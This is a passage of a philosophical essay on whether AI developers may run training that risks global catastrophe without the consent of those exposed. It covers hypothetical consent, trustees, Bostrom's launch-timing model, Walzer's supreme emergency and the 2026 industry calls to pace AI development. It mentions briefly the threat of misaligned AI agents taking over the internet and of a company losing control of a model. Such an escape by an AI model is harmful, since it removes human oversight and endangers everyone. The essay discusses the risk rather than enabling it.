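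This is a good argument against requiring everyone's consent for every project, but a weaker one against requiring it for dangers that could kill everyone. Railways, dams and sewers posed no such risk that we know of. A rule limited to those dangers would have stopped very little, except perhaps the Trinity test.

Even that rule needs a threshold, because no action is perfectly safe. Häggström observes that whenever he crosses a street he might start a chain of events that ends in global catastrophe, much as a wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 helped to start the First World War. He wouldn't object to an AI model with a 1 in 10³⁰ chance of ending civilization, but he hesitates at one in a million. The expected number of deaths would then be 8,000, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on". But he doesn't think this settles the question, because decision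 theorists still disagree about how to weigh tiny chances of enormous losses.

People won't agree unanimously on a threshold either. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!* (2026), accepts that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban on superintelligence, and asks instead for the consent of "a solid majority of the world's population". If 60% of adults said yes, more than two billion adults would have refused, and about as many children would have had no vote.

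The philosopher Pak-Hang Wong considered a similar problem in *Consenting to Geoengineering* (2016). Geoengineering means deliberately altering the climate to counter global warming, for example by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. Nobody could opt out of its effects. Wong separates two reasons for wanting consent. It can make a decision legitimate, and it can justify a risk to the particular person who bears it. A majority vote might be enough for legitimacy, but it does little to justify the risk to a woman who voted no, or to her baby, so they are owed some other justification.

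### What would people have agreed to?

A surgeon who operates on an unconscious accident victim relies on hypothetical consent, the agreement the patient would have given if asked. This seems acceptable because nearly everyone in that position wants to live, and the patient gets the benefit as well as the risk.

Wong also discusses implied consent, which experts infer from people's choices in similar situations. On this view, people who ride motorcycles accept a certain level of danger in return for a benefit, so an engineer may expose them to another danger just as large for a similar benefit. Wong objects that this assumes that the two dangers can be compared objectively and that people's values stay the same from one part of life to another. It would also let the experts who make the comparison consent for everyone without talking to them.

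Hypothetical consent has a different weakness, because an agreement that nobody made doesn't bind anyone. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagined an owner who would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday, before learning on Tuesday that it was valuable. The buyer can't demand it for $100 on Wednesday just because the owner would have agreed on Monday. Wong adds that if people would accept a decision because it is fair, then its fairness may be what justifies it, and the imaginary agreement is redundant.

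For AI, the imaginary agreement also depends on which options people are given. In the invented case, the farmer in Kenya would surely prefer the company's 1% risk to the rival's 3%. If she could also choose to have no run at all, she might well refuse both. The company chose which options to compare, so her preference between them doesn't show that she accepts the risk.

Reasonable people would also give different answers. Wong thinks decisions about geoengineering depend on a person's whole idea of a good life, and so do decisions about AI. One woman might risk a great deal to live for centuries, while her sister might think eighty years is plenty and not want to live in a world run by machines, however healthy she was.

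Wong concludes that the kind of consent people want depends on the kind of democracy they believe in. Supporters of participatory democracy will want actual agreement, while supporters of representative democracy may be satisfied if citizens would accept the institution that makes the decision. The second standard helps justify a decision by Congress to Americans, but the farmer has no comparable reason to accept Congress.

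Hypothetical consent is more useful for ruling risks out than for authorizing them. If the only people who would accept a risk are those who profit from it, that is a strong reason to forbid it, even though nobody has actually refused.

### Exchanging risks fairly

Nobody asks your permission before driving past your house, and perhaps that is all right because you may drive past theirs. In other work on the ethics of risk, Hansson proposes that we may expose a person to a risk if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Roads nearly fit this description. Even people who don't drive get ambulances and food in the shops, and most of them accept a similar danger from everyone else.

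The farmer in Kenya exposes nobody in San Francisco to anything like a 1% chance of death. She might benefit from new medicines or better advice about crops, but nobody has promised her either. A developer could make the exchange fairer by binding itself to share the benefits, but the exchange would still be unequal because only the developer would decide how much danger she faced.

A fair system must also still be acceptable when everyone uses it. If every adult drives, the roads are more dangerous but still worth having. If each of the 193 members of the United Nations carried out one training run with an independent 1% chance of causing human extinction, humanity would have about a 14% chance of surviving them all. If only two or three countries may take such risks, they have an exclusive privilege, which needs some other justification.

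### Justifying it to the person worst placed

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon held that an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that permitted it. To apply this test, we compare people's objections one by one instead of adding them up, so a million people who would each save an hour a week don't outweigh one person who would die. Although the company has more customers than the farmer's village has people, on this view it matters only whether any single person has a complaint as serious as hers.

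It is harder to say how serious her complaint is. If we imagine that the catastrophe has happened, she has lost everything and nobody could justify the run to her. But by that reasoning nobody could justify driving either, since some drivers will kill a child. If we discount her complaint because the chance of catastrophe is only 1%, it might be weaker than someone else's complaint about waiting.

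Suppose a healthy girl of seven has about 65 years ahead of her, and a man of seventy has cancer that will kill him within two years. A 1% chance of extinction shortens her life by 0.65 years on average. If the run has a 5% chance of producing a cure in time, and the cure would give him 15 more years, cancelling the run takes 0.75 years from him on average, so he has the slightly stronger complaint. The 5% is probably far too generous for one training run, and with a 1% chance of a cure he would lose only 0.15 years. But a principle that protects the worst-placed person can't exclude him just because a disease, rather than a company, put him in that position.

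### Trustees

When people can't consent, a trustee has to decide for them, as parents do for their children. Parents may consent to a dangerous operation on a sick child because she stands to gain from it. But they may not enter a healthy child in an experiment that could lead to better medicines for other people but has a 1% chance of killing her. A trustee's permission therefore counts only if taking the risk is good for the people the trustee acts for.

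More than twenty years after his chapter on dirty hands, Thompson (2010), in *Representing future generations*, proposed trustees for people who aren't born yet. He thinks democracies favour the present, partly because politicians serve short terms and answer to living voters. He rejects hypothetical agreement as a remedy because today's decisions affect who will exist, so we can't coherently imagine future people as parties to an agreement that might prevent their own birth.

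This is related to the philosopher Derek Parfit's non-identity problem. If a wasteful energy policy changes who meets whom, it also changes which children are born. The people who inherit the damage can't say the policy made them worse off, because without it they wouldn't exist.

Thompson also doubts that anyone can know what distant generations will want. He therefore gives his trustees the narrow job of protecting the democratic process, so that future citizens have at least as much capacity to govern themselves as citizens have now. The trustees could temporarily stop a government action that would seriously damage that capacity, but judges would have to review their challenge. They could also make governments publish "posterity impact statements" to justify any such damage.

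A lasting loss of human control would destroy people's capacity to govern themselves, so these trustees would have an obvious reason to challenge a training run that risked it. Extinction fits less neatly, because Thompson assumes that there will be future citizens, and extinction would leave nobody to be denied a vote. In discussing non-identity, he says that "something like the value of human flourishing in the future" needs representing. That would cover extinction, but he admits that political representation, which normally needs constituents, doesn't suit such an abstract value.

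Thompson's trustees could challenge a dangerous run but couldn't authorize one, because he gives them no power to give away future people's self-government. Nor could future citizens hold the trustees to account, since many trustees would be dead before those citizens were born. *Who should represent future generations in climate planning* (2022) addresses this problem by asking which representatives future generations could hypothetically accept. This is a more modest use of hypothetical consent, because future people would only have to accept the person who decides, not the decision itself.

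Thompson warns against separating foreign and future citizens too sharply. People living in the United States in 300 years may descend from people who now live anywhere in the world, so today's borders matter less the further ahead we look. He thinks an international trustee will eventually be necessary, but notes that United Nations member states have always blocked formal proposals for a guardian of future generations.

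His argument is about foreigners who don't exist yet, but the farmer exists, knows what she wants and can object. A trustee who decided for her without asking would be treating her like a child, as the United States treated the Marshall Islanders when it was their trustee.

Thompson's own model could give her a representative, which would be better than a trustee. He borrows from the tribunes of the plebs, officials in the Roman Republic who could veto laws to protect a class that otherwise went unrepresented. As he points out, the plebeians, unlike future people, existed and elected their tribunes. People outside the countries that build advanced AI could also elect tribunes, with the power to delay a dangerous run, and could refuse to re-elect one who let them down, which future people can't do.

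### The cost of waiting

A trustee who refused every risk might serve people badly. Disease, ageing and other causes kill about 170,000 people a day, and superintelligence might save many of them. Bostrom (2026) argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that building it is more like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition than like Russian roulette.

In his simplest model, only people alive now count, and they have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence goes well, medicine reduces everyone's yearly chance of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of roughly 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies immediately. With a chance *x* of disaster, launching raises average life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, so any risk below about 97% is worth taking.

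Bostrom then considers delaying the launch while safety researchers reduce the risk. Let *m₀* be the yearly death rate now (1/40), *m₁* the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and *r* the continuous rate at which safety work reduces the risk. His formula for the best launch date implies that people should launch once the risk has fallen to (*m₀* − *m₁*) / (*m₀* + *r*). The table applies this threshold to four speeds of safety work.

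| Safety work reduces the risk each year by | Launch once the risk is down to | Wait if the risk starts at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18.6% | 8 months |
| 20% | 9.8% | 3.2 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years |

Waiting is pointless if safety work is very slow, and a long wait is unnecessary if it is very fast. The hypothetical company with a 1% risk should go ahead immediately in every row of the table.

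Bostrom's more elaborate models change the dates but not the general pattern. People who dislike gambling with their lives should wait somewhat longer, and people who expect a much better life afterwards should wait less. He also thinks safety work will go fastest once developers have the finished system to study, so he favours moving quickly until they have it and then pausing, often for months or a few years, before full deployment.

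He says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, and it leaves out future generations. In the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers.

At a 96% risk, the average person gains 16 years of life expectancy, but that average combines a 4% chance of living for 1,400 years with a 96% chance of dying at once. Hardly anyone would take that bet. Häggström guesses that the average person wouldn't accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. He has no survey to support this, but he is probably right that most people care about more than their own remaining years. Many would care whether humanity continued after them.

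He also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent, which he thinks suggests "a shockingly elitist mindset". That seems harsh for a paper about timing, but the omission matters because of the surgery analogy. A surgeon has to ask a conscious patient first, even when the operation is clearly in their interest, and a competent patient may refuse even for a bad reason. Bostrom's calculation could be a good argument to put to voters, but it can't replace asking them.

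The strongest reply is that nobody consented to waiting either. The expected death toll of the 1% run is 80 million, about as many people as die of all causes in 470 days. If the run ended those ordinary deaths more than 470 days sooner, it would on average save more lives than it took. No single training run is likely to do that, and counting lives this way favours the run, because the people who die on an ordinary day are mostly old, while a catastrophe would also kill every child. Still, some delays would lead to more deaths than the danger they avoided, and the people who died waiting would have had no more say than the farmer.

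If each person could veto both going ahead and waiting, neither would be allowed. A veto only over going ahead favours people who lose little by waiting. Bostrom points out that the old, the sick and the poor have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose. He thinks people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich ones, even though their populations are younger. On this reasoning, the farmer might have a better reason to accept the risk than a healthy software engineer in California, provided the treatments reached her.

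There is a similar dispute about solar geoengineering. Pacaol and Tumulak (2026), in *Earned Consent*, argue that refusals to consent to it can sometimes be overridden. This seems right for some dangers. If an asteroid were heading for Earth, one government's refusal shouldn't stop everyone else from deflecting it. The case for hurrying AI is weaker, because launching it, unlike waiting, might kill everyone.

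### The Faust parameter

Scott Aaronson's Faust parameter is the highest chance of extinction a person would accept in return for advanced AI. Aaronson himself would accept up to 2%. According to Häggström, Aaronson's reason is that many other things threaten to wipe us out anyway, and the hope that AI will save us from them is worth the risk. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Aaronson writes that he doesn't fully accept the prediction that an unaligned AI will sooner or later kill everyone.

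His reason concerns the survival of the species, whereas Bostrom's concerns how long individuals live. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, made a similar comparison between the one-off risk of launching a superintelligence and the risk that accumulates every year without one. In his model, it is roughly time to launch when another year of safety work would reduce the launch risk by no more than the risk added by waiting that year. Binder found that accepting risks of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, although he called any such estimate very speculative.

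Unlike Faust, who bargained with his own soul, someone who accepts a 2% chance of extinction also risks everyone else's life. Suppose all eight billion of us named the highest risk we would accept, and governments adopted the median. Up to half of humanity would then face more danger than they had accepted. A limit low enough to satisfy 90% of people would still be too high for the other 800 million. Only the lowest limit anyone named would satisfy everyone, and someone would surely name zero, so one person could again veto any risk.

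A Faust parameter therefore describes the risk one person would accept, and even well-informed people differ enormously. Bostrom's simplest model has a break-even point of 97%, nearly fifty times Aaronson's figure. Häggström declines to give an exact limit, but says his is far above 1 in 10³⁰ and far below the current danger, which he puts at well over 10%. He thinks developers should have to show that a model's risk is small before they release it. This rule is sensible when the public hasn't agreed on a limit, because it doesn't apply the most optimistic person's figure to everyone.

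### Causing a danger and failing to remove one

The argument about delay assumes that leaving people to die of disease requires the same permission as endangering them. Suppose a company invents a drug that would let people live for centuries, but has a 1% chance of killing everyone who takes it. If the company secretly puts the drug in the world's water supply, it commits an appalling crime, even if, by Bostrom's calculation, most drinkers would gain on average. If it leaves the drug in the laboratory, dying patients may have a serious complaint, but hardly anyone would say that the company needed their permission to do so.

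Some philosophers, including many utilitarians, reject this distinction. For them, a death someone could have prevented is as bad as a death someone caused, and only the totals matter. They could still want a vote, because people know things about their own hopes and fears that a model leaves out. But on their view, a large enough gain could justify putting the drug in the water without a vote.

I think the distinction holds, but it is a better defense for companies that hold back than for governments. A government that bans a training run stops other people from attempting a rescue, rather than just declining to attempt one itself. It needs authority to do that, but ordinary democratic authority seems sufficient. Medical regulators already delay drugs until companies have tested them, and some patients die in the meantime. Their families can complain to the legislature that gave the regulators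 their power.

Dying people abroad can't complain to that legislature. An American ban might deny a Kenyan patient a cure, and she has no vote in the United States. But her position differs from the farmer's, because the ban doesn't put her in any new danger. Her country would also be free to develop the cure itself, unless the ban was international. In that case, the governments that agreed to it would owe her a justification too.

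The distinction also applies to the race argument. In the invented case, the company would cause the 1% risk itself but would only fail to prevent the rival's 3%. Preventing a larger danger can be a good reason to create a smaller one, as when firefighters burn a strip of forest to stop a wildfire. But we usually expect firefighters to have the authority to do this and to know that the wildfire is coming.

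A pause is also easier to correct than an extinction, because a government that has waited too long can stop waiting. But Bostrom warns that a short pause could become a permanent ban, especially if a single international body controlled it, and that the people in charge might decide at each launch date that it was still too soon. He suggests that they might always be people who were neither very old nor very sick, and so had little reason to hurry. An expiry date would at least make them defend each extension, and it would help if some of the people voting on extensions were seriously ill.

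## May a company's leaders go ahead without authorization?

Suppose the company in the invented case looks for someone to authorize its training run and finds nobody who passes all four tests. Its leaders still think their run has a 1% chance of causing a global catastrophe and a rival's would have a 3% chance. No law stops them, so they could start the run anyway.

Thompson leaves open that an unauthorized decision could be right, so his account doesn't strictly forbid a company's leaders from going ahead. But they would commit a second wrong besides creating the danger, by deciding for eight billion people who never gave them that power. They also couldn't share the guilt with the public, although employees who knowingly worked on the run would carry some of it.

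That matters when deciding who pays for the damage. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, de Wijze thinks that when democratic leaders do a necessary wrong, all their citizens, including those who opposed the decision, owe something to the victims, perhaps through higher taxes. That seems fair for a war that a country's elected legislature approved. If an unauthorized training run injured a million people, taxpayers would probably still pay for their care, but they could demand that the company reimburse them.

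### Two private figures

Thompson's remaining charge is that acting without consent casts doubt on the decision itself. The charge is serious here because the leaders estimated both risks themselves. Suppose their estimate is half the true risk for their own run and twice the true risk for the rival's. Then their run has a 2% chance of catastrophe and the rival's has 1.5%, so going ahead is the greater evil. Mistakes of that size are easy to make when nobody can measure the risks, and the leaders have a motive to make both.

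The rival's leaders may well believe the reverse, that their own run carries a 1% risk and the company's carries 3%. An outsider with no reason to trust one side more than the other would put both at 2%. Replacing one run with the other would then not reduce the risk.

Philosophers call a related problem the unilateralist's curse. Suppose five companies could each do the same run, which has a 3% chance of catastrophe, and they estimate the risk at 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5%. Each will go ahead only if its estimate is below 2%. Four hold back, but the run still happens because the company that most underestimated the risk goes ahead. If they had compared estimates first and used the average, 3%, none would have started. So even leaders who care only about choosing the lesser evil have a reason to let other people check their decision.

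### Supreme emergency

We sometimes excuse officials who act without consent because they had no time to ask. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), Walzer developed an extreme version of this idea, which he called supreme emergency. The danger had to be both close and monstrous. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought Britain's deliberate bombing of German civilians was gravely immoral but justified until roughly the end of 1941, while a Nazi victory seemed likely, and simply immoral after that. He later applied much the same standard to dirty hands in general, allowing them only when "the ongoingness of the community" was at stake. His own example of dirty hands, a candidate who made a deal with a ward boss to win an election, would not meet that standard.

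An AI catastrophe is certainly monstrous enough. But Walzer wrote that the destruction of a community's way of life would be the greatest loss imaginable "except for the destruction of humanity itself", and the company's own run might destroy humanity. The company can reply that the rival's run would be even more dangerous, but that reply again depends on the private figures.

Some leaders fear a rival for a different reason. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026) wrote that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". That danger is closer to the one Walzer had in mind, since it threatens a people's freedom. The encyclopedia entry objects that Walzer conflates the survival of a people with the survival of their way of life, although communities have often coped with foreign rule and sometimes done fairly well under it. Some Americans might accept a 1%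 chance of death to avoid living under a foreign dictatorship, but they can't accept it for the farmer in Kenya, whose freedom might not be at stake.

Walzer also reserved the exception for political communities. He thought a person in mortal danger may fight back against the attackers but may not kill bystanders to survive. Communities seemed to him to have "larger prerogatives", though he admitted he wasn't sure he could explain why. A company losing a race is much more like the person than the community. If its leaders say they are defending their country, they should let the country decide whether they may go ahead.

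De Wijze, who says democracy isn't a suicide pact, sets a lower bar than Walzer's later one. Serious danger to citizens' lives is enough for him if the response can't wait. But he says that consulting people first is "clearly the preferred option" where possible, and that violations should be rare and end as soon as the danger does. An AI race meets neither of the last two conditions, because each new model from a rival brings back the same emergency.

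### Was there time to ask?

Developers may be right that the danger is close, but a close danger can still leave time to consult people. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei worried that a swarm of misaligned AI agents could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. Congress, however, authorized the use of military force three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and a large training run takes months.

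The companies have also had years to seek authorization. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from the delay. But the companies could have kept building while pressing for a body able to say yes or no when the models became dangerous.

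Sam Altman did propose something like that, and in the same month he told a Senate committee that he would create an agency to license the most capable models. But NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* describes OpenAI's support for binding rules in September 2026 as a reversal, and reports that the company had lobbied against some of the California bills it now endorses.

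A real emergency is still possible. If a foreign laboratory were a week from launching a system with a 50% chance of killing everyone, and a company could stop it only by launching a much safer one first, hardly anyone would expect the company's leaders to wait for a vote. They would still have to explain how the emergency arose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that leaders who plead necessity must also try to change the circumstances that forced them to act, or their plea should "ring hollow". A driver who speeds downhill on worn brakes may be right to steer into a parked car instead of a crowd, but he still has to answer for speeding. Amodei concedes that being ahead in AI also accelerates the field, so the careful companies have helped to create the emergency they use to justify their actions.

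Walzer distrusted terrorists who said they had no alternative, because their resort to terror was "ideologically last, not last in an actual series of actions". The encyclopedia entry points out that he never showed the same suspicion towards governments. If we apply his test to AI companies, we have to ask what they tried before going ahead without authorization.

### What the companies asked for in 2026

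In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), and more signed later. They wrote that AI might soon automate AI research and advance beyond people's ability to control it, and that competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*). Anthropic and OpenAI welcomed the letter (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, CNN).

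The signatories wanted a way to slow or stop AI development but had not agreed on when to use it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thought this was why so many people could sign. One of them, Danny Sawyer of Google, said deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and could do more harm than good, but preferred having a plan to reacting in a panic during a crisis.

Amodei went further in September and wrote that companies must slow down the improvement of their models. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of improvement, and that democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the outside evaluators. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*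 reports that he also wanted companies to set standards together without waiting for laws, because laws take time.

OpenAI made its own appeal on 9 September, asking Congress for compulsory testing standards, independent assessments and incident reports before the session ended in December, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reglas federales obligatorias para la seguridad de la IA avanzada* (2026) notes that the company didn't endorse a particular federal bill but wanted to define the conditions that would justify slowing or stopping development.

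These requests matter because people who only wanted an excuse to race probably wouldn't ask the government to restrain them, and because the requests are at least a start on changing the circumstances. But none of the companies asked permission for its next training run. OpenAI called for binding rules six days after it started releasing GPT-6 Astra. Amodei wrote that "society must have a say in how this technology is used", which falls short of a say in whether a company builds it. In November he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and promised that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it couldn't build AI safely, which leaves that judgment to Anthropic. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objected that Amodei doesn't explain why he expects to notice if safe building turns out to be impossible.

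President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and China dismissed it as a "Cold War playbook", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. According to NDTV, critics close to the White House say the biggest companies want rules that protect their dominance and raise costs for smaller competitors. OpenAI says the rules should cover only the handful of companies building the most powerful models, which partly meets that objection. Elon Musk supported Amodei but thought research was unlikely to slow down. He suggested that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public instead, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. That would reduce misuse, but it wouldn't help if a company lost control of a model in its own data center.

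A developer's best claim to authorization is probably that it asked to be restrained and the elected president refused. But Trump rejected a general slowdown without approving any particular level of risk. The company could complain that the government refused to restrain it, but it can still stop on its own.

### Does stopping need permission too?

On Thompson's test, someone can help to cause an outcome by failing to act, so a company that held back could be among the causes of a catastrophe its rival brought about. It might deserve some blame, especially if it had not tried to stop the rival in other ways, such as by warning governments.

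But like the company that leaves its drug in the laboratory, an AI company that chose not to build its next model wouldn't have needed anybody's permission. Consent matters because it lets someone do what the people affected could otherwise forbid, and nobody outside the company has a right to its next model. An existing customer, such as a hospital that has come to depend on a model, may be entitled to notice before the company switches it off, but that would only require the company to stop carefully and wouldn't justify another training run.

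Stopping together is harder to do without permission. If the leading developers agreed among themselves to slow down, competition authorities might suspect a cartel, and with some reason, since companies that jointly hold back products can raise prices and claim safety as the motive. Amodei says that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and will need government support. That permission is much easier to get than permission for the run, because an ordinary national government can weigh its consumers' interests against the danger without having to speak for people abroad whose lives a run would put at risk.

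So it matters what Amodei means when he calls a pause undesirable. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant developer. If he would, his objection is mainly about rivals, and governments could remove it by agreeing on a pause. If he wouldn't, competition has little to do with his objection, and he has already decided on everyone's behalf that the benefits are worth the danger.

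### What the leaders would owe

Leaders who still thought they had to go ahead could do a lot to reduce the second wrong. They could start by publishing the figures behind the race argument: their own risk, the rival's risk, and the chance that their run would make the rival stand down. They should do this before the run and include the reasoning and the views of employees who disagreed.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that voluntary disclosure has limits. Mowshowitz approves of Anthropic's and OpenAI's promise to let in outside evaluators, but says the companies haven't given them the full access employees have, partly to protect trade secrets. He also complains that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's law and kept a separate policy that it takes more seriously.

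Next, the leaders would have to ask someone a question specific enough to answer, such as "We plan to start this run in six months and think it has a 1% chance of ending in catastrophe. Will you allow it?" "Please regulate us" is too vague. For an American company, Congress would be the obvious place to start. Congress couldn't accept the risk on behalf of Kenyans, but its refusal on behalf of Americans might be enough to rule out the run.

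The leaders would also have to accept a refusal, and promise to do so before they knew the answer. Moving the run to a more permissive country would break that promise. If nobody answered, they would have to wait, even though they might lose their lead, because a request isn't genuine if they would make it only on the condition that they could go ahead regardless.

Finally, they would owe compensation if things went wrong. Amodei argues, in passages that Mowshowitz quotes, that AI laws shouldn't weaken companies' existing liability and that obeying those laws shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits. But he would make companies pay only when they failed to take reasonable care, which is too lenient for a risk that nobody authorized. American courts already make people who blast with explosives pay for the damage even if they were careful, and the standard for a company that risks strangers'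 lives should be at least as strict.

Liability can't cover the worst cases, though. American regulators typically value preventing a death at around $13 million. At that rate, a disaster that killed a million people would cost $13 trillion, more than six times what Anthropic was worth when it went public. The 80 million expected deaths in the invented case come to about $1,000 trillion, several times the world's yearly economic output, so no insurer could cover even the expected loss.

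### Should anyone punish them?

Walzer thought a leader with dirty hands should face a penalty, even though we wanted him to do what he did. He admired the revolutionaries in Albert Camus's play *The Just Assassins*, who kill for a good cause and accept execution for it. Politicians who break moral rules for reasons of state usually face no such penalty. Walzer also saw that punishing them would dirty our own hands, because we would be hurting people who had, in a way, done right.

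According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Neil Levy and Tamar Meisels disagreed. If the leader had no acceptable alternative, it seems wrong to blame him. And if the citizens share his guilt, it is hypocritical to shame him alone while the rest enjoy the benefits. De Wijze seems torn. In a table, he says to remove an ordinary wrongdoer from power and punish him. For a leader with dirty hands, he suggests punishment but not removal, and puts a question mark after each.

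Both objections are much weaker against AI leaders who act without authorization. Nobody can confirm that they had no alternative, because the evidence is their own guesswork, and the public can't be hypocritical about a decision it didn't make. De Wijze's hesitation about removing a leader makes sense when the leader did right in an emergency, but people who aren't sure the company's leaders did right have less reason to keep them in charge.

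The law would have to punish leaders for starting an unauthorized run, whether or not it led to catastrophe, just as it punishes drunk drivers who hit no one. Otherwise it would punish only leaders whose run ended in catastrophe, and by then there might be no courts left. But it is unfair to jail people for something that was legal when they did it, and the US Constitution forbids it. Until a legislature makes unauthorized runs a crime, the public can shame the leaders, refuse to buy from their company, and press its owners to replace them.

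Harsh penalties might deter a leader who faces a real emergency. Walzer would presumably answer that a good leader accepts the punishment willingly. A leader who would go ahead only if sure of escaping punishment probably doesn't think the step is all that necessary.

The leaders could also remove much of the doubt about their motives by agreeing beforehand to give away whatever they gain from an unauthorized run. If the run succeeds, the company's executives and founders may become enormously rich, which gives everyone, including the leaders themselves, a reason to doubt that they did it to protect people from a worse rival. Walzer's candidate similarly doubted whether he made his deal for the cause or for himself.
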